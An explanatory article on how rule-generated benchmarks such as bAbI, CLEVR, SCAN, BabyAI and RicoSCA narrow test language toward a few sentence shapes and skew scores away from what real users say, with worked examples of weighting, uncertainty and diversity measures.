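# How rule-generated benchmarks bias the evaluation of language-understanding systems toward simple linguistic patterns

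## What rule-generated benchmarks are and why people build them

A benchmark is a set of test items with known right answers and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems meant to do the same job. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) recounts that language researchers have used benchmarks as an alternative to the Turing test, because benchmarks supply training and test data and a numerical score that can show small improvements.

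A rule-generated benchmark is a test set whose sentences a program produces by following rules that its builders wrote. The rules determine the right answer to every question, and the program can generate as many questions as anyone wants. But people seldom talk the way these sentences are written, so a system may score well on the benchmark and still misunderstand its users.

### The basic terms

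An *utterance* is one sentence or fragment that someone speaks or types to a system, such as "Most recent deep learning papers". A *command* is an utterance that asks for an action, such as "open the door on your left".

A *template* is a sentence pattern with slots for a program to fill. The template "How many [colour] [material] things are there?" becomes "How many red things are there?" when the program puts "red" in the first slot and leaves the second empty. A *grammar* is a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases. For example, one rule might make a command from "go to" plus a description, and another might make a description from an article, a colour and an object. Together, these rules can produce "go to the red ball".

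A *logical form* is a formal expression of a sentence's meaning that a computer can execute. For the question about red things, it is `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, which takes everything in the scene, keeps what is red, and counts what remains. Some grammars produce a logical form together with a matching sentence, which researchers call a *canonical utterance*. Canonical utterances tend to be accurate but stiff, like "article that has the largest publication date" where a person would say "the newest article".

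### Four sources of test sentences

The cheapest way to get sentences is to have the program write them. The next cheapest is to have crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, reword the program's sentences. Wang, Berant and Liang made this a standard method in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (2015). They wanted to train a semantic parser, a system that turns sentences into logical forms, for subjects nobody had yet asked a computer about. They showed each of the program's sentences, called canonical utterances, to ten workers and collected 12,602 reworded examples across seven subject areas.

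Workers can also write freely, without an example sentence to copy. The labellers for *VUT* (2021), a model of smartphone screens, could refer to an object on a screen with any phrase they liked, such as "Go to the next screen". The last source is the log of a running product, which records what people typed or said while using it. Logs do not include the correct answers, and they are not available until the product is in use.

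Herzig and Berant (2019) give three of these wordings for the same request in *Don’t paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*. The free-writing row below is an invented example.

| Source | How it might word the request |
| --- | --- |
| A program | "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" |
| A worker rewording the program's sentence | "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" |
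| A worker writing freely | "Which of California's rivers is the longest one?" |
| A user | "What is the longest river in California?" |

The last wording comes from GeoQuery, an older collection of geography questions that Herzig and Berant treat as the language of real users. The worker in the second row fixed the grammar but kept "traverses" and "the largest length", which illustrates why rewording a program's sentence does not turn it into one a user would write.

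In practice, benchmark questions come from a mix of sources. For one benchmark about pictures, researchers wrote one or two templates for each kind of question, paid crowd workers to rewrite them, and then used a program to fill in the rewritten templates.

### Five benchmarks that recur in the literature

bAbI, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) presented in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* in February of that year, consists of 20 sets of questions about characters who walk around and pick things up, each set meant to test a single reasoning skill. The picture benchmark just mentioned is CLEVR, from December 2016. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, built it from computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in order to find out which kinds of visual reasoning a system lacks. In November 2017 came SCAN, in which Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without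 Systematicity*, paired 20,910 navigation commands such as "jump around right" with the actions they call for, to test whether neural networks can combine familiar words in new ways.

BabyAI followed in October 2018. It places an agent in a grid of rooms and gives it commands in a small subset of English, to measure how much training the agent needs before it can follow such commands. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, count 2.48 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible instructions from a grammar that fits in a small figure. RicoSCA, from May 2020, holds 295,476 commands for operating Android apps. Li, He and colleagues (2020) made it for *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, to teach a model to link a phrase to the screen element it refers to, which is called grounding.

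These benchmarks are all still in use. Ten years after bAbI appeared, *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) used it and described its small vocabulary as suitable for systematic evaluation but a possible limit on generalisation.

### The builders' case

The most obvious attraction is that the program can generate the labels, meaning the right answers, along with the questions. When bAbI's simulation sends a character to the playground with a football, the same program can output the football's location. CLEVR's generator runs each question's logical form on its record of the scene to get the answer. Johnson and colleagues produced nearly a million questions this way, 853,554 of them distinct, without anyone having to look at a picture and answer.

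Li and colleagues' work allows a direct comparison of the effort involved, because they built a human-made test set, PixelHelp, as well as the rule-generated RicoSCA. For PixelHelp, they took instructions from Google's phone help pages and had people carry out each one on a simulated phone while software logged every tap. They considered this the ideal kind of data but found it hard to scale. PixelHelp has 187 instructions, while RicoSCA has 295,476 generated commands. The help-page instructions have two to eight steps and the generated commands have only one, but that difference is far too small to account for the gap.

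Rules also let a builder decide what the test covers. Wang and colleagues point out that WebQuestions, a collection of real questions, contains none with a numeric answer, so a parser trained on it never learns to give one. A grammar has no accidental holes of this kind, since the builder can see every rule and generate sentences that use each of them. The argument concerned training data, but it carries over to tests: a collected test set cannot expose a failure on a kind of question that nobody happened to ask. (A grammar still has the holes its author left in it. Wang and colleagues list some of their own, such as "show me each author's most cited work".)

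Many builders care more about control than cost. When a system wrongly answers a question about a photograph, it may have failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly, or lacked some piece of common knowledge, and the answer alone does not show which. A right answer can mislead too. Johnson and colleagues note that in collections of natural questions, people mostly ask what covers the ground when snow covers it, so a system can answer "snow" without using the picture. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

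CLEVR's builders turned to generated questions because natural questions invited shortcuts. They balanced the answers within each family of questions, so a network that received the question without the picture got about 12.5% of the colour questions right, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours. People now criticise generated tests for inviting shortcuts too.

The same control lets a builder change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Weston and colleagues modelled bAbI on software testing, where each small test checks one behaviour. One of its tasks asks both "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" The questions use the same words but have different answers, so a system that ignores word order can get both right only by luck. Lake and Baroni used control to decide what to withhold from training. In one experiment they trained networks on the 16,990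 SCAN commands that require at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that require between 24 and 48. The test used only words from training, but it required longer action sequences than the networks had seen, and some commands paired familiar phrases in new ways, such as "jump around left twice" with "walk opposite right thrice". Commands logged from real users would probably be hard to split this cleanly.

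Recent writers still give these reasons. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for systems that handle both pictures and text, says that CLEVR's templates make wording and labels less ambiguous and let researchers diagnose skills such as counting and comparing separately.

The third argument has grown stronger since developers began training language models on much of the public web. A published test may end up in the training data along with its answers, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. A generator can produce new items after the training data was collected, and two benchmarks from 2026 rely on this.

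*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) tests whether models can analyse research data. From a starting number, or seed, it builds an imitation research project with folders and data files, and a program then generates questions about the files from templates. One example ends by asking for "the median value of the 'residual_glucose' variable". A language model can then reword it to ask for "the median amount of glucose remaining after fermentation" without changing the answer. Because the exact contents of each file are known, the program can also produce questions that have no answer, such as one asking for the median of rows that do not exist. In a benchmark made from published studies, an expert would have to judge whether a question was unanswerable.

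The other, EVM-QuestBench, tests whether models can write code for cryptocurrency transactions. A typical command is "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT", where BNB and USDT are two currencies. For each run, software picks one of several templates for the task, draws new amounts, executes the model's code on a copy of the blockchain and checks the resulting balances. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVM-QuestBench*, ran 20 models five times each this way, and say that the changing numbers prevent trivial memorisation. That seems right, but only the amounts are new. The sentences around them always come from the same 373 templates, which a language model wrote, a change from 2016. New amounts therefore protect against a system that has memorised answers but do much less against one that has become used to the patterns.

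The people who build these benchmarks have mostly been modest about what a good score shows. Johnson and colleagues wrote that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", since someone could hand-build a system that handles CLEVR's simple shapes but would be useless elsewhere. Weston and colleagues called their tasks "not a substitute for real data". They claimed only that a system that fails the tasks will probably fail real tasks that need the same reasoning; a system that passes may still be far from understanding text. Bentham and Srikumar warn that generated data may contain regularities for future models to exploit.

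### Training on generated text and testing on it

Generated sentences can train a system or test it, and these uses call for different standards. The uses are easy to confuse because bAbI, CLEVR and SCAN each produce both training and test items with a single generator.

A developer who is short of data can generate sentences for training and evaluate the resulting system on other data. Li and colleagues trained their grounding model on RicoSCA and kept PixelHelp for evaluation. They conceded that their grammar does not cover every way of talking to a phone, but were satisfied that it worked for training. Testing on natural language can then show how much unnatural training sentences hurt performance. When Herzig and Berant trained a parser on reworded canonical utterances, it averaged 51.3% on two sets of natural questions, compared with 84.9% for a parser trained on natural questions.

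If the test sentences are also generated, the parser's score would not reveal its weakness with natural questions. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) recommends that researchers make evaluation realistic first and accept artificial training data in the meantime, since a test needs far fewer sentences than training does and so costs less to make realistic. "Ecologically valid" research matches the conditions of real use, and the paper lists CLEVR and BabyAI among the projects that depart from it by using synthetic language.

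Sometimes a high score on a rule-generated benchmark shows only that a system has mastered the generator's patterns. This can happen with gSCAN, a 2020 successor to SCAN that puts commands into a grid of coloured shapes. Each command consists of a verb, a description of an object and sometimes an adverb. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, noticed that the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" still pick out the same square and the same manner of walking in any order. Two models in their comparison scored 97.7% and 98.6% on gSCAN, but those scores don't show whether a model uses the structure of the sentence or only registers which words are in it. The original SCAN was also generated from a grammar, but shuffling its commands does destroy their meaning, because nobody could then tell "walk twice and jump thrice" from "walk thrice and jump twice".

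## How generating text from rules narrows its language and shifts the score

gSCAN's commands all follow one short pattern, but generators with more varied rules narrow the language too. The easiest way to see how is to follow one of them from start to finish. RicoSCA's rules suit this because there are few of them and their subject is familiar. Qian, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Grounding for User Interfaces*, extended the rules with more phrasings and more ways of saying where something is on the screen.

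Both sets of commands were for training, but a benchmark written with the same rules would have the same regularities.

### From a button to a command

The program starts with a screen's *user interface (UI) tree*, a list of everything an app displays on that screen. The tree records each element's type, name, position and some properties. One entry might be a button named "Cancel", with the coordinates of its corners and the property `clickable=true`. The program turns this entry into a command in four steps.

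It begins by picking a verb phrase. Qian and colleagues' list includes "click", "select", "type", "tap" and "go to", and Li and colleagues used "tap", "click" and "press" interchangeably. Most of these describe what the user's fingers do. People can also name what they want to achieve. Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Natural Language Commands to Web Elements*, asked crowd workers to think up actions for web pages, and the workers wrote commands such as "follow on facebook", "change language" and "send them a tip". A builder could add "follow" to the list of verbs, but it fits only certain buttons, and the UI tree does not record which. (The workers earned a bonus for avoiding an element's exact words, so their commands are better evidence of what people can say than of how often they say it.)

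Then the program describes the target by its name, type or location. For the Cancel button, Qian and colleagues' rules give "the button with name Cancel", "the Cancel button" or just "Cancel". Other rules use the coordinates to produce phrases like "at the top of the page" or "appearing in the menu next to the login button". The name comes straight from the tree, so the command often contains the exact string that the system will find on the screen. One of Pasupat and colleagues' workers, however, wrote "click sign in" for a link labeled "Login". Another wrote "please close this notice for me" for a button that showed an X. The hidden text stored with that button was "Hide", so a rule that copies stored names would produce "click Hide", which is an odd command for someone who sees an X.

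Before joining the parts, the program checks which verbs apply. If the element is a clickable button, "click" and "tap" are allowed and "type" is not. This keeps out nonsensical commands, but it also guarantees that every command is possible. Real users sometimes ask for a button that is on another screen or not in the app at all, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Because the target is always present in the test, a system loses no points for always tapping something, however poor the match.

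Finally, the program puts the verb in front of the description, which gives "tap cancel", "tap the cancel button" or "tap the cancel button next to login". People can use other orders. One worker wrote "in the search bar, type testing", with the location first. People may also add a "please", give a reason, or change their mind halfway through.

Replacing the rules with a language model does not automatically remove this structure. In *UI-E2I-Synth*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write instructions for screen elements. When they prompted it to write as a computer user, its instructions tended to sound like an assistant's, as in "Fill your details in the input field". To fix this, they had the model choose the action, the text to enter and the description of the target separately, and then combine them. The wording is freer than RicoSCA's, but each instruction is still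 an action plus a target.

### Many items, few sentence shapes

Suppose a toy version of the generator has four verbs ("tap", "click", "press" and "select"), the three ways of naming a button given above, and a location phrase that can be added at the end or left out. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sentence shapes. With 1,000 buttons to fill the slots, it can produce 24,000 different test items, but they have only 24 shapes. Ten times as many buttons would give 240,000 items and no new shapes. A fifth verb would add six shapes, all of which would start with the verb.

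If the training items come from the same generator, the test will almost certainly contain no unfamiliar shapes. Even in a random draw of 200 training items, the chance that a particular shape is missing is (23/24)<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.0002, so the chance that any of the 24 is missing is below half a percent. Holding back some buttons for the test, like drawing new amounts in EVM-QuestBench, only puts new fillers into familiar sentences.

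A large number of items can also make a score look more precise than it is. If a system gets 90% of the 24,000 items right, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. This is a fair estimate of how much the score would vary with another batch from the same generator. But if success depends mostly on the shape, the system gets nearly all the items of a given shape right or nearly all of them wrong. The test then amounts to about 24 observations, and the standard error is about 6 points. Even that understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the 24 shapes are a random sample of what people say.

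The same arithmetic applies to published benchmarks. Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN as the successor to gSCAN. Its simplest part has 675 distinct commands, each paired with 180 different grids, which gives 121,500 items.

BabyAI is a more striking case because its count of 2.48 × 10<sup>19</sup> instructions sounds like the opposite of narrow. The grammar of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues contains 31 different words. A description consists of one of two articles, one of six colours or none, a kind of object, and one of four location phrases or none. This makes 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each of the four kinds of object, which are doors, balls, boxes and keys. The rest is multiplication:

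| Form of instruction | Number |
| --- | --- |
| "open" a door | 70 |
| "pick up" anything but a door | 210 |
| "go to" anything | 280 |
| "put" anything but a door "next to" anything | 210 × 280 = 58,800 |
| All single clauses | 59,360 |
| One clause, or two joined by "and" | about 3.5 billion |
| One of these, or two joined by "then" or "after you" | 2.48 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Replacing every description with a blank leaves only 820 arrangements of verbs and connecting words. Four have one verb, and 16 have two verbs joined by "and". The other 800 join two of those 20 with "then" or "after you" (2 × 20 × 20). Apart from connecting words, every clause in all 820 starts with its verb. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues kept the language small on purpose, and they limited the use of "and" and "then" so that people could read the longest instructions.

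A benchmark's builders can use its items to cover more patterns instead of more names. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, did this for Compositional Freebase Questions, or CFQ, a benchmark of questions about films, companies and family relations, with answers from Freebase, a public database of facts. CFQ has 239,357 questions, and no two of them differ only in the names. When verbs and similar words are blanked out along with the names, 49,320 patterns remain. Keysers and colleagues note that they could have added questions almost at will by reusing each pattern with other names. By their count, CLEVR's nearly one million questions share 423 patterns.

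### What the generated commands have in common

A count of patterns measures how much the sentences vary, but not what they all leave out. The following table uses the toy generator's Cancel button as an example and pairs each regularity with an invented utterance that breaks it.

| Every generated command | A person might say |
| --- | --- |
| copies the label from the screen | "Tap the stop button" |
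| puts the verb first | "The Cancel button, tap that" |
| describes the target explicitly | "Tap the other one" |
| avoids pronouns | "Now tap it" |
| includes both a verb and a target | "Cancel" |
| asks directly | "I don't want to order this after all" |
| has one intended meaning | "Go back" |
| is free of slips | "Tap Close, no, Cancel" |

Linguists call the missing words in "Cancel" *ellipsis*. A program could easily produce this example by dropping the verb. Phrases like "and the other two" are harder to produce because the missing part depends on what happened before, so the program needs a record of the conversation and a rule for what people leave out.

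Pronouns raise the same problem. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* gives the example "pick up my shoes, then bring them to the living room". BabyAI has no "them" or "it" for an object already mentioned, so its instructions must describe the object again. CLEVR has a few pronouns, all written into the templates by hand. In a set of restaurant-booking dialogues modelled on bAbI, the user says "it", as in "instead could it be for six people" and "instead could it be in bombay", but the word always means the booking, and a system could ignore it without losing anything.

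*Indirect requests* are harder to generate because their wording may have nothing in common with the action. In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2024) give the example of "It's cold in here" as a request for more heat. They note that people often talk to each other this way, but dialogue benchmarks contain too few such requests. In another example, "I usually watch Netflix on this device, can we play the song there?", the right answer is the television. A simple template filled from a list of playback devices would not mention Netflix. The team had language models write the requests and crowd workers check them.

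Even these requests had to have a single meaning. The crowd workers marked every value that an utterance might mean, and an utterance that fitted more than one failed the check. For example, "tickets that give me additional benefits" could refer to two fares. Keysers and colleagues likewise made sure that each name in CFQ refers to one thing and avoided sentences with more than one grammatical reading. The main attraction of generated tests is that a program can supply the right answer, but it can do so only if there is exactly one. The tests therefore exclude utterances that would make a human helper ask "which one do you mean?" Pasupat and colleagues did get vague commands from their workers, such as "log in" on a page with several "Sign In" buttons. The answer key usually had the most prominent button, which is a sensible guess about what the user meant, though the words alone don't determine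 it.

Some regularities come from rules that builders add to make the sentences sound better. Wu and colleagues list ReaSCAN's artifacts in an appendix. Verbs and adverbs always occupy the same positions. It is always clear which object a clause beginning with "that is" belongs to. Size comes before colour, so "small red circle" can occur but "red small circle" cannot. The word "box" appears only after "inside of", so a system could learn to predict one from the other. Two mentions in a command always refer to two different objects, which Wu and colleagues say is generally not true in the real world.

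ReaSCAN's rules exclude redundant wording such as "the square that is in the same color as the red circle", since "the red square" is shorter and means the same. This stylistic rule removes many awkward sentences, but it also makes "same color as", "same shape as" and "same size as" much rarer in ReaSCAN than the other relations. A system trained on ReaSCAN therefore gets less practice with those three phrases.

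### Regular sentences can be hard to read

Generated text can also be difficult, as questions in CFQ show. One is "Was Eric Massa a cinematographer's parent's sibling's American sibling?" Another asks about a film's "prequel's sequel's art director", though the prequel's sequel may well be the original film. A third is about what the "director, cinematographer, and star" of a film "direct, edit, produce, and executive produce".

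Questions can grow long because some rules can apply to their own output. The rule that turns "X" into "X's parent" works equally well when X is already "a cinematographer's parent", and the rule for joining verbs with "and" can join any number of them. Keysers and colleagues capped the number of rules per question and filtered out oddities such as a question about "a female person whose gender is female". But they also chose the final questions to cover all levels of complexity evenly and to include unusual combinations of rules, which presumably makes long questions more common than they would be among users' own questions.

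Opinions differ on how well the controls worked. Keysers and colleagues printed 50 randomly chosen questions and described only three as debatable. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* calls some CFQ questions hard to understand because they join so many noun or verb phrases. The 50 questions support this criticism, at least if the standard is what somebody might actually ask. Most are grammatical and have a clear meaning, but it is hard to imagine anyone asking them.

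The patterns in a rule-generated benchmark are simple in the sense that they are regular: a modest set of rules accounts for every sentence. "Parent's sibling's American sibling" is hard to read because the reader has to keep several relatives in mind, but its structure is just the possessive rule used three times. Questions that people find easier can be impossible to generate. The CFQ paper leaves negation, comparatives and words like "every" for future work, so the benchmark's rules cannot generate "Which films did George Lucas not direct?"

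Regular language can still be hard for a machine. CFQ has 443 rules, against 38 for SCAN, and the three kinds of neural network that Keysers and colleagues tried did badly when the test combined the rules in ways that the training data had not. This is a real weakness, but the difficulty came from new combinations of familiar constructions. A system could learn to handle those without getting any better at understanding "log in" or "It's cold in here".

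Generated screen commands can also be too long. Qian and colleagues noticed that their generated expressions could be longer than the ones people wrote and more often located the target by its neighbours. They allowed up to 55 words, while the commands that Pasupat and colleagues collected from people average about four. A person who sees only one Cancel button has little reason to add "next to login", but the published rules don't make the extra phrase depend on whether there is a second one. ReaSCAN has the opposite fault because it bans redundancy. Li and colleagues, whose rules Qian and colleagues started from, described their own commands as tending to be brief, so sentence length alone is not enough to judge how natural a benchmark is.

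### From wording to score

None of this affects a score unless a system handles some kinds of sentence better than others. To see how large the effect can be, divide the test sentences into types. The overall accuracy is then the sum, over all types, of the type's share of the test multiplied by the accuracy on that type:

A = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n</sub>

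Here w<sub>1</sub> is the share of the first type, a<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy on it, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a system gets 96% of direct requests right and 64% of indirect ones. On a benchmark with 90% direct and 10% indirect requests, it scores 0.90 × 96 + 0.10 × 64 = 92.8%. If its users make 55% direct and 45% indirect requests, they will get the right response 0.55 × 96 + 0.45 × 64 = 81.6% of the time. The benchmark score is 11.2 points too high for these users, even though every answer was marked correctly. Their error rate is 18.4%, about two and a half times the benchmark's 7.2%.

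The 11.2-point error is the difference in the share of direct requests (0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two types (96 − 64 = 32 points). If either difference were zero, there would be no error, so a system that handles both types equally well gets a fair score even from a benchmark that overrepresents one type. A benchmark with too many of the sentences a system handles poorly will understate how well it serves users. With more than two types, some errors may cancel out, which can make a benchmark's score accurate by chance.

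Liu and colleagues' results allow the same calculation with a real system. Their benchmark separates explicit instructions, which mention an obvious feature of the target, from implicit ones, which describe its function or its relation to nearby elements. This division works the same way in the formula as the one between direct and indirect requests, though the two differ slightly. UGround, a model that finds screen elements, got 65.8% of the explicit instructions right and 47.1% of the implicit ones. Because 63% of the instructions are implicit, its overall score was 54.2%. If only 10% were implicit, the score would have been about 64%.

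The mix of explicit and implicit instructions can even change which system scores higher. OmniParser, another system in the comparison, scored 54.3% on explicit instructions and 52.4% on implicit ones, and was about one point behind UGround overall. It would trail by almost ten points if 10% of the instructions were implicit, and would lead if more than about 68% were.

The 63% comes from instructions that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers selected and reviewed, so it doesn't measure what users do. Other builders made different choices. For *IGG* (2026), a benchmark in which the target may be out of sight at first, annotators avoided naming the steps that would reveal it, so "Scroll down and click Kai" became "Find Kai in the direct message list". *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) instead made instructions more explicit, so that a model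 would need less background knowledge. "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click a button with a funnel icon. *BiGrounder* (November 2026) tests one model on five current benchmarks with different styles of instruction, some of which leave the user's intent implicit. An average over such benchmarks is again a weighted sum, with weights that nobody has matched to users.

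The calculation so far assumes that accuracy within a type carries over from the benchmark to users, which often overstates accuracy for users. Their direct requests include "get rid of this", while the generator's are all variations on "tap the Cancel button". If the invented system gets 96% of the generated direct requests right but only 90% of the users' own, the users' figure drops from 81.6% to 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 64 = 78.3%. The gap is now 14.5 points, of which 11.2 come from the mix of types and 3.3 from the wording within one type. Wording seems to have mattered a great deal for one version of Li and colleagues' model, which did extremely well on RicoSCA commands kept out of training but poorly on the help-page instructions, probably because it had picked up characteristics of the synthetic data.

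The worst case is a benchmark that leaves out a type of request altogether. Without any indirect requests, the invented system's score is its accuracy on direct ones, 96%. Suppose we know from other evidence that 45% of users' requests are indirect. The direct requests then contribute 0.55 × 96 = 52.8 points to the system's accuracy on users' requests. The indirect requests contribute nothing if the system fails on all of them and 45 points if it gets them all right, so its accuracy on users' requests lies between 52.8% and 97.8%. Adding more direct requests to the benchmark would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of users' requests that the benchmark never includes. If that share is also unknown, the score sets no useful limits on the system's accuracy for users.

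A system that scores 96% on direct requests may still do much worse on indirect ones, so its true score may not be near the top of the range. In an experiment by Mannekote and colleagues, a small dialogue model identified the value that the user wanted in 51.2% of ordinary requests and 13.3% of indirect ones. Language models wrote those indirect requests, so the drop might be smaller or larger with requests from real users, and the researchers did not claim that the most capable models would have the same trouble.

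Even a small sample of the missing type of request greatly reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a tester collects 100 indirect requests from users and the system gets 64 right. The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, but because indirect requests make up 45% of the total, this adds only about 4 points of uncertainty either way to the overall figure. If the accuracy on direct requests is reliable, the range for overall accuracy, previously 45 points wide, narrows to between about 77% and 86%. The tester would learn more about those users from 100 well-chosen utterances than from another 24,000 generated commands.

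## Comparing a benchmark's language with users' language

To measure how much a benchmark's wording differs from users' wording, a tester samples user utterances, pairs them with benchmark items that mean the same thing, and compares the two sets on vocabulary, length, sentence structure, number of distinct templates, and the frequency of features such as negation and pronouns. These features are easy to count, but the choice of sample and the pairing can change the result completely. Several published comparisons skip the pairing.

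### Choosing the utterances

In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had language models write search queries for a British car-sales site and compared them with three sets of queries that people wrote.

| Who wrote the queries | Number of queries | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 118,098 | 17.6 |
| Annotators who read a description of a buyer | 1,058 | 15.0 |
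| Annotators who thought up their own search | 156 | 9.5 |
| Visitors to the live site | 15,304 | 4.8 |

The generated queries are only slightly longer than the ones annotators wrote from a description, but more than three times as long as the visitors' queries, which include "BMW 330i" and "electric corsa".

The reference set also affects which generator looks best. The team generated queries with nine kinds of prompt and ranked the prompts by how close their queries were to each human set. The rankings based on the live site and on the annotators' own searches differed on only one of the 36 pairs of prompts. The ranking based on the description-based queries differed from the live site's on nine. So the 156 queries from people who thought up their own search were a better stand-in for the live site's queries than the 1,058 from people who were shown a description, probably because the description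 influenced their wording.

A product that nobody uses yet has no logs of user requests. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, had this problem with a university chatbot, so they asked students what they had recently needed to know and got 322 questions from 89 people. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*, interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 about what a phone assistant could do for them and collected 249 requests. Remembered or imagined requests may differ from real ones, but these participants were not given sentences to reword.

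Detecting rare features takes a sample of a few hundred utterances. If 1% of users' requests contain a negation, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. The number of people sampled also matters because each person has habits, so 249 requests from 28 people are less representative of users in general than 249 requests from 249 people would be.

### Separating what people want from how they word it

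Zhan and colleagues compared older adults' requests with the instructions in MobileWorld, a benchmark for software that operates a phone. Of the requests, 19.3% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", and 12.9% relied on something visible on the screen, such as "Screenshot this page". MobileWorld had no instructions of either kind.

This difference is large, but the two sets also contain different kinds of requests. MobileWorld concentrates on long tasks that involve several apps, while the older adults wanted help with everyday matters such as payments, font sizes and ringtones. Someone who wants louder sound can complain that it is too quiet, but a long errand is harder to request that way. Some of the difference may therefore come from what people wanted, and the comparison can't show how much.

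Herzig and Berant have a neat way of keeping these apart. Let z be what a person wants, written as a logical form, and let x be the utterance. The probability of meeting a particular meaning in a particular wording is then

p(x, z) = p(z) × p(x | z)

Here p(z) is how often people want z, and p(x | z) is how often the people who want z word it as x. A *meaning mismatch* is a difference in p(z) between the benchmark and users, and a *language mismatch* is a difference in p(x | z) between them.

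Suppose that 30% of the requests in a shopping app are to cancel an order, and that 5% of those requests are worded "tap the cancel button". Cancel requests with this wording then make up 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of all requests. A generator that picks evenly among 100 buttons, and then evenly among the 24 sentence shapes of the toy example, produces this command 1/100 × 1/24 = 0.04% of the time, so it is 36 times too rare in the benchmark. Most of this gap arises because only 1% of the generator's commands are to cancel, which is 30 times too few. The wording contributes little, since the generator uses it for 4.2% of its cancel commands, close to the users' 5%.

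To compare wording alone, the tester works out the logical form of each user utterance and looks for benchmark items whose logical form is the same apart from names. Some utterances will have no match, and the tester should report their share because it measures the mismatch in meaning. The remaining pairs show the differences in wording.

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, compare the question "How long did Rylan Goodwin's lesson last?" with a longer one about "a customer with a first name as Rylan" that corresponds to the same database query. They attribute the difference in wording to what the asker knows, since the longer question repeats the names of the database's columns, which most users have never seen. The people who wrote the questions in Spider, a widely used benchmark of database questions, knew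 the query language and often named such columns outright.

Sorting both sets of questions by topic takes less expertise than working out their logical forms. Kucia and Gawlik did this with the students' questions and 1,851 questions that a language model had written from the university's documents. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. Across all topics, they calculated a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.203 bits, on a scale from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap.

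Sampling alone can produce a divergence above zero. Across 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the typical divergence from the full generated set was 0.016 bits. This is far below the observed 0.203 bits, so the difference in topics is real.

The chatbot's search still did worse on the students' questions in six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared, so differences in topic don't explain the whole drop. However, questions on the same topic can still ask for very different things.

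### Measuring variety, and misreading the measures

Three measures of variety cover most needs. The *type–token ratio* measures variety of vocabulary:

type–token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

The *pattern ratio* measures variety of structure. The tester replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "tap the cancel button" becomes verb–article–noun–noun, and calculates

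pattern ratio = number of different patterns ÷ number of sentences

The *compression ratio* reflects repetition of any length:

compression ratio = size of the text ÷ size of the same text after compression

Compression programs such as gzip save space by storing a repeated string once and pointing back to it, so repetitive text has a high compression ratio. Computing this ratio on parts of speech instead of words shows how much grammatical structure repeats.

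Here are ten commands from the toy generator, each with an invented user utterance that means the same.

| Generated command | User's wording |
| --- | --- |
| tap the cancel button | stop this order |
| tap the login button | log me in |
| click the cancel button | cancel |
| click the search button | open search |
| press the login button | sign in please |
| press the save button | don't lose my changes |
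| select the search button | where do I search |
| select the save button | keep this |
| tap cancel | never mind |
| click login | login |

The generated commands contain 36 words, of which 10 are different: four verbs, four button names, "the" and "button". Their type–token ratio is 10 ÷ 36 = 0.28. The user utterances contain 25 words, of which 22 are different, for a ratio of 0.88. The generated commands follow two patterns, for a pattern ratio of 0.2, while the ten user utterances follow ten patterns, for a ratio of 1.

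The measures point in the right direction here, but they are easily distorted. The type–token ratio changes with sample size even when the language stays the same. It rises from 0.28 to 0.40 if the tester keeps only the first 25 generated words to match the size of the user sample, and falls to 0.03 if the generator writes ten times as many commands with the same ten words. New names also distort the ratio. Giving each command its own one-word button name raises it to 16 ÷ 36 = 0.44 without adding any new sentence shapes, and misspellings have a similar effect.

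The compression ratio also depends on length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 2.62 for 500 news articles, but only 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. When the team compared summaries from several language models, StableLM's were the longest and looked the most repetitive, but after they cut all the summaries to equal length, Llama-2's looked more repetitive. Cutting a text hides any repetition near its end, however, and one random sample may differ from the next. For short commands, a sensible compromise is to draw many random samples with the same number of words from the benchmark and from users' language, and average the results.

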